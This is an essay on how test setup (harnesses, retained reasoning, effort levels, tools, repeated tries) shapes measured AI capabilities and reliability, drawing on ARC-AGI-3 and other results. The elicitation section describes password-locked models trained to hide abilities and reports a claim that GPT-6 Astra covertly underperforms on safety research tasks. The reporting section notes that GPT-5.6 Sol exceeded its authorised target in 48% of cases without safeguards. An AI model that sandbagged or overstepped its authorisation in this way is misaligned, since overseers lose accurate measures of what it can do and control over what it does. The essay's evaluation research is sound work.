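reliability in use = Σ_c w_c s(θ, c)

Here w_c is the share of use that takes place under conditions c. If users could reproduce the tester's setup, the reach can't be lower than the success rate in the test. Apart from sampling error, a test therefore gives a lower bound on what the weights can do, but it gives no bound on reliability. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with a hurried prompt, 60% in the tester's setup and 90% with good tools and memory. If 70% of users write hurried prompts, 20% copy the tester and 10% supply the tools, the average success in use is

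0.7 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 35%

The test score of 60% then understates the model's reach by 30 points and overstates its reliability by 25.

The range of things a model can do is meaningful only with some limit on the conditions. Qiu and colleagues proved that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if given a suitable prompt, but whoever writes that prompt has done the programming. Evaluators have to decide how much outside help a model can get before the result no longer counts as its own ability, and they disagree.

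### What differed between 70% and 100%

The disagreement is clearest over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, but no stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a human baseline. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline, so a score of 70% doesn't mean it solved 70% of the games.

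GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of 70.3% and 100% came from different harnesses, the software that controls what a model reads and which tools it can use. Faisal (2026) also reports both scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains how the harnesses differ. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

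OpenAI had found in July that these two features were important, when it investigated the poor scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

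A model can save many tokens by remembering a game's rules. Suppose it takes 2,000 tokens to work out the rules and 100 to choose a move. Over 50 moves, a model that has to work out the rules every time writes 50 × 2,100 = 105,000 tokens, while one that remembers them writes 2,000 + 50 × 100 = 7,000.

This comparison keeps the weights the same and changes only what the model reads at each step. Theory suggests the direction of the effect, because written steps extend what a transformer can compute only if it can read them back. But the result is not evidence of a new regime, because ordinary forgetting explains the gap and a fixed set of games can't show whether a larger class of problems has become solvable.

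Other models also did better with the adapter, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.7% for Fable. This must be an adapter score, because Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz had given 79% in November). Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard setup and trails it by 2 with the adapter. The adapter scores are all so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the models. The standard scores differ more, but they probably depend partly on how well each model takes notes.

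Readers can easily mix up the two columns. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasted this with the 62.7% that the same model scored on the benchmark's own software, which is the standard setup. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% in the standard setup in July, so comparing that with 99.9% suggests a gain of 92 points. Using the standard setup for both models, and assuming it didn't change in between, the gain is 55 points, which is still a very large improvement in the model itself.

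### How much help is too much?

ARC Prize reports the two results separately because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. When OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI argues that its products retain reasoning, so a test without this feature measures a configuration that few customers use. Both are right for different purposes, since choosing between models requires a common setup and predicting what ChatGPT will do requires ChatGPT's setup.

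Custom harnesses are harder to judge. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Strands Agents, which makes another harness, reports 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%.

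Part of Schema's gain came from extra attempts. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, this time at Sol's highest reasoning setting, and kept the better result. A rerun can raise the score even if the model is no better. The testers could also pick the better result because they knew the scores, which users often don't.

A more serious objection is that a harness can contain its designer's solution. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize excluded such harnesses from its official leaderboard for this reason. The result also suggests testing harnesses on games their designers have never seen, since a harness that still helps there supplies a general aid such as memory and leaves the model to find the solution.

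A sandbox where the model can run code is probably that kind of aid. In one such setup, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no code interpreter or even scratch paper. Joint performance is the right measure of what a deployed system might do, provided that users will have the same tools.

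### More effort, with and without memory

Developers let users set how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six of these effort levels in both harnesses and recorded the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
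| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

From low effort upwards, the standard scores rise by less at each step, with gains of 21.1, 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical. But the model scored only half as much at low effort as it did with none, so an evaluator who had tested just those two levels would have concluded that reasoning harms the model.

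Going from low to maximum effort added 45.2 points in the standard setup but only 0.6 with the adapter. The adapter added 80.5 points at low effort and 35.9 at maximum. How much extra reasoning helps therefore depends on whether the model can keep it, and testing one setting at a time would miss this. The 100% ceiling exaggerates the contrast, because no setting could have added much to a score of 98%.

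The maximum effort setting was the cheapest in both harnesses, so an effort level is not a token budget. This may be because a model that plans better finishes in fewer actions and rereads its history less often. Across the games and effort levels at which both harnesses succeeded, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

More reasoning can also hurt. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, scored 7.9% on the 500 problems of MATH-500 with its long "thinking" mode on, and between 44% and 52% with it off, which is the default. The limit was 32,768 tokens in both modes. In thinking mode, the model repeated itself until it reached that limit on 93% of the problems, so it finished too few answers to score much higher. GPT-6 Astra then edited about 128,000 of the model's weights, or 0.016%, and the thinking-mode score rose to 48.1%,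 which is within the range the unedited model reached with thinking off. When Astra edited a small Google model that rarely loops, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

The edit fixed a fault that users could avoid by changing a setting. A tester who ran only the thinking mode would have greatly underestimated what the original weights could do, and giving the model more tokens would not have helped if it kept repeating itself.

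The effort setting can change which of two models looks stronger, even among the leading models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, at maximum effort but ties with its rivals at 62 one setting lower.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

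All of these changes of setup concern what a model can do at all, and measuring how reliably it does it takes a different kind of test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, developed from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models got credit only for answering consistently correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

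The size of the fall reveals something about the errors. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions and never on the others, it would score 97% however often the tester repeated them. If instead it had an independent 3% chance of failing at each try, it would get five tries in a row right with probability

0.97^5 ≈ 0.86

The observed fall is therefore about what five independent tries would produce. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and a variant can be harder than the original, so the match doesn't show that the tries were independent. But many of the errors must have occurred on some tries or variants and not others, so a single correct answer was weak evidence that the next would be correct.

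The gap between reach (solving a task at least once in several tries) and reliability (solving it every time) is much wider for harder tasks. A model with a 70% chance of success solves a problem at least once in five independent tries 99.8% of the time, but solves it all five times only 17% of the time. The 99.8% figure is relevant to a researcher with a proof checker, who needs only one correct proof, while the 17% figure matters to a company that lets the model handle five payments without supervision.

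Extra reasoning helped far less on the exam's visual questions than on its text questions, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning can't recover a detail that the model never picked up from the image. To predict how much a larger reasoning budget will help, an evaluator therefore needs to know why the model fails.

Detecting rare failures takes far more trials than most tests include. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

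A test can also overstate performance if the model saw the questions, or similar ones, in training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the ARC Prize Foundation reports record scores only on hidden tasks for this reason. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on a hidden set in the official harness, although the hidden games may be harder.

Real use can also require an ability that the test didn't measure. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on games in which it had to discover the goal, yet Mowshowitz writes that it has extreme difficulty working out what a user wants, and that most of the feedback has been negative. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, so a model can confirm that it has found the goal, but it can rarely confirm a user's intentions in this way.

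### Finding abilities that a model does not show

Elicitation means trying to find the conditions under which a model performs best. Its success is normally hard to judge because nobody knows how well the model could have done. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They knew the models' true ability, so they could measure how much of it each method recovered without the password. Fine-tuning (further training of the weights) on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered all of it.

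In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the hidden ability harder to recover. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they trained models with circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind the ability when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering vectors did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods helped, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can use it.

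These experiments are good evidence that a model can fail on several reasonable prompts and still have an ability that a little fine-tuning would bring out. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary models, since the researchers hid the abilities on purpose. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could teach the model something new. This is less likely with only a handful of examples, because they contain too little information to teach a broad skill from scratch.

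Whether the definition of reach should include fine-tuning depends on who has the weights. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are free to download, so an evaluator should include it. If customers can only send prompts to a company's servers, reach is limited to what they can achieve with prompts, tools and repeated attempts, unless someone steals the weights.

Hidden ability may no longer be limited to models that researchers build to have it. According to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's model does worse on such tasks than it could, without revealing it. If so, a low score on one of these tasks is poor evidence that the model can't do it.

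### Parameters, compute and other predictors

Direct testing is expensive, so evaluators and regulators look for quantities that predict its results. The number of parameters is the easiest to obtain but among the least informative. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles, scored 35.7%. ARC Prize reports 42.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model about 355 times as large. The two may not have faced the same puzzles, and the small model can do little else, but an evaluator who knew only its size would have predicted a score near zero.

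Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a better guide to capability when training methods stay the same, but they soon change. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have contributed most to recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

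Suppose training becomes three times as efficient every year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, developers could train an equally capable one with 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so an equally capable model trained three years from now would fall below the threshold.

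Kaplan's point concerns how much computation it takes to produce a set of weights. Training compute can't show, even in principle, what those weights do under different conditions. For example, GPT-6 Astra's training compute was the same when it scored 17.5% and when it scored 99.9%.

Measurements inside a model describe its particular weights but seldom establish what the model can do with them. For example, Llama-3.1-8B formed an internal map of a grid from its context, but models with such maps often can't use them flexibly. An internal sign of an ability is a good reason to try harder to elicit it. The absence of such a sign is less informative, because the ability may take a form that the researchers weren't looking for.

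Results on one test can also mislead about results on another. GPT-5.6 beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 92.5% to 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but it trails 7.8% to 72.4% on ARC Prize's list for ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6's ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the harness that discarded its reasoning. If Sonnet's comes from the adapter, much of the reversal is due to memory. The most dependable predictor is therefore a test under the conditions of use, and it becomes less dependable as those conditions change.

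### Are gains from setup predictable?

A reasonable sceptic would say that these gains are predictable, because performance usually rises smoothly with extra reasoning before levelling off, and the effects of better prompts and tools can be estimated like any other trend. The best evidence for this view comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, in which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the benchmark scores of dozens of public models. They found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against a measure of general capability. The same approach let them predict how much techniques such as chain of thought would help stronger models.

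The sceptic can also explain the ARC-AGI-3 results. A harness that makes a model forget its plans will lower its score, and OpenAI acknowledges that the same problem had surprised it before on another public benchmark. On this view, evaluators need only configure their tests properly for the usual trends to hold.

A model's average score can rise smoothly even when its performance on single tasks changes suddenly. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, which makes success on each game close to all or nothing. Suppose a model masters each of 100 games at a different skill level, and those levels are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Its average score then rises by 10 points for each unit of skill, although every game jumps from failure to success. A forecaster could predict the average very well and still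 be wrong about whether the model can do the one task that matters for safety.

The smooth trends also apply mostly to settings that vary by degree, such as the amount of reasoning. Retained reasoning was either on or off, and its effect ranged from 16.5 to 47.7 points across four models. Someone who applied the gap measured for Fable to Argon would have predicted a score of 66% with the adapter, when the actual score was 97.5%. An experimenter could test whether the underlying effect is gradual by retaining the reasoning from only the last one, two, five or ten moves. A steady rise in scores would support the sceptic, while a jump at a particular length would suggest that the model needs some minimum amount of memory to form a working plan.

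Current evidence suggests the sceptic is mostly right about average scores when one setting changes gradually. The sceptic's claim is much weaker for changes that let a model keep its work, run code or check its answers. Evaluators should expect to measure the effect of those changes for each model.

### What to report and when to retest

A capability claim should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce the conditions. This includes the model version, the prompt, the tools, what the model retains between steps, what happens when its history grows too long, the token and time limits, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, and who or what selected the best one. The claim should also state which safeguards were active. For instance, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one evaluation without the safeguards that the company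 uses in production.

Testing every combination of harness, effort level and tools is rarely affordable. The 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and six effort levels, cost about $358,500. Repeating them with three sets of tools would cost over $1 million, even without repeated tries to measure consistency. A cheaper plan is to try many combinations on a small sample of tasks, then run the full test on two of those combinations. One should match normal use, with repeated tries and reworded tasks to estimate reliability. The other should be the strongest combination from the small trials, to estimate the best the model can do.

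Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commit to elicit their most capable models' abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse them could, and to match the tools and surrounding software expected in use. A test that discards a model's reasoning would not meet this commitment if the product retains that reasoning. They also commit to update their risk assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, including through new tools or more computation at run time, so a change of setup can require a new assessment even when the weights stay the same.

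Evaluators can examine how the failed runs ended to decide which changes are material. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored below 0.5%. That analysis prompted OpenAI to look through its own model's attempts, where it noticed the missing reasoning.

The share of runs that stop at a limit puts a bound on how much a larger budget can raise the score. Suppose a model solves 50% of its tasks, gives wrong answers on 20% and runs out of tokens on 30%. If a larger budget leaves the completed runs unchanged, it can raise the score to 80% at most. If only 2% of runs had run out of tokens, it could add at most 2 points, and retesting would be less urgent. The bound doesn't apply to a change that affects every run from the start, such as retained reasoning or a new tool. The old score is then a poor guide,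 and the evaluator should repeat the test.
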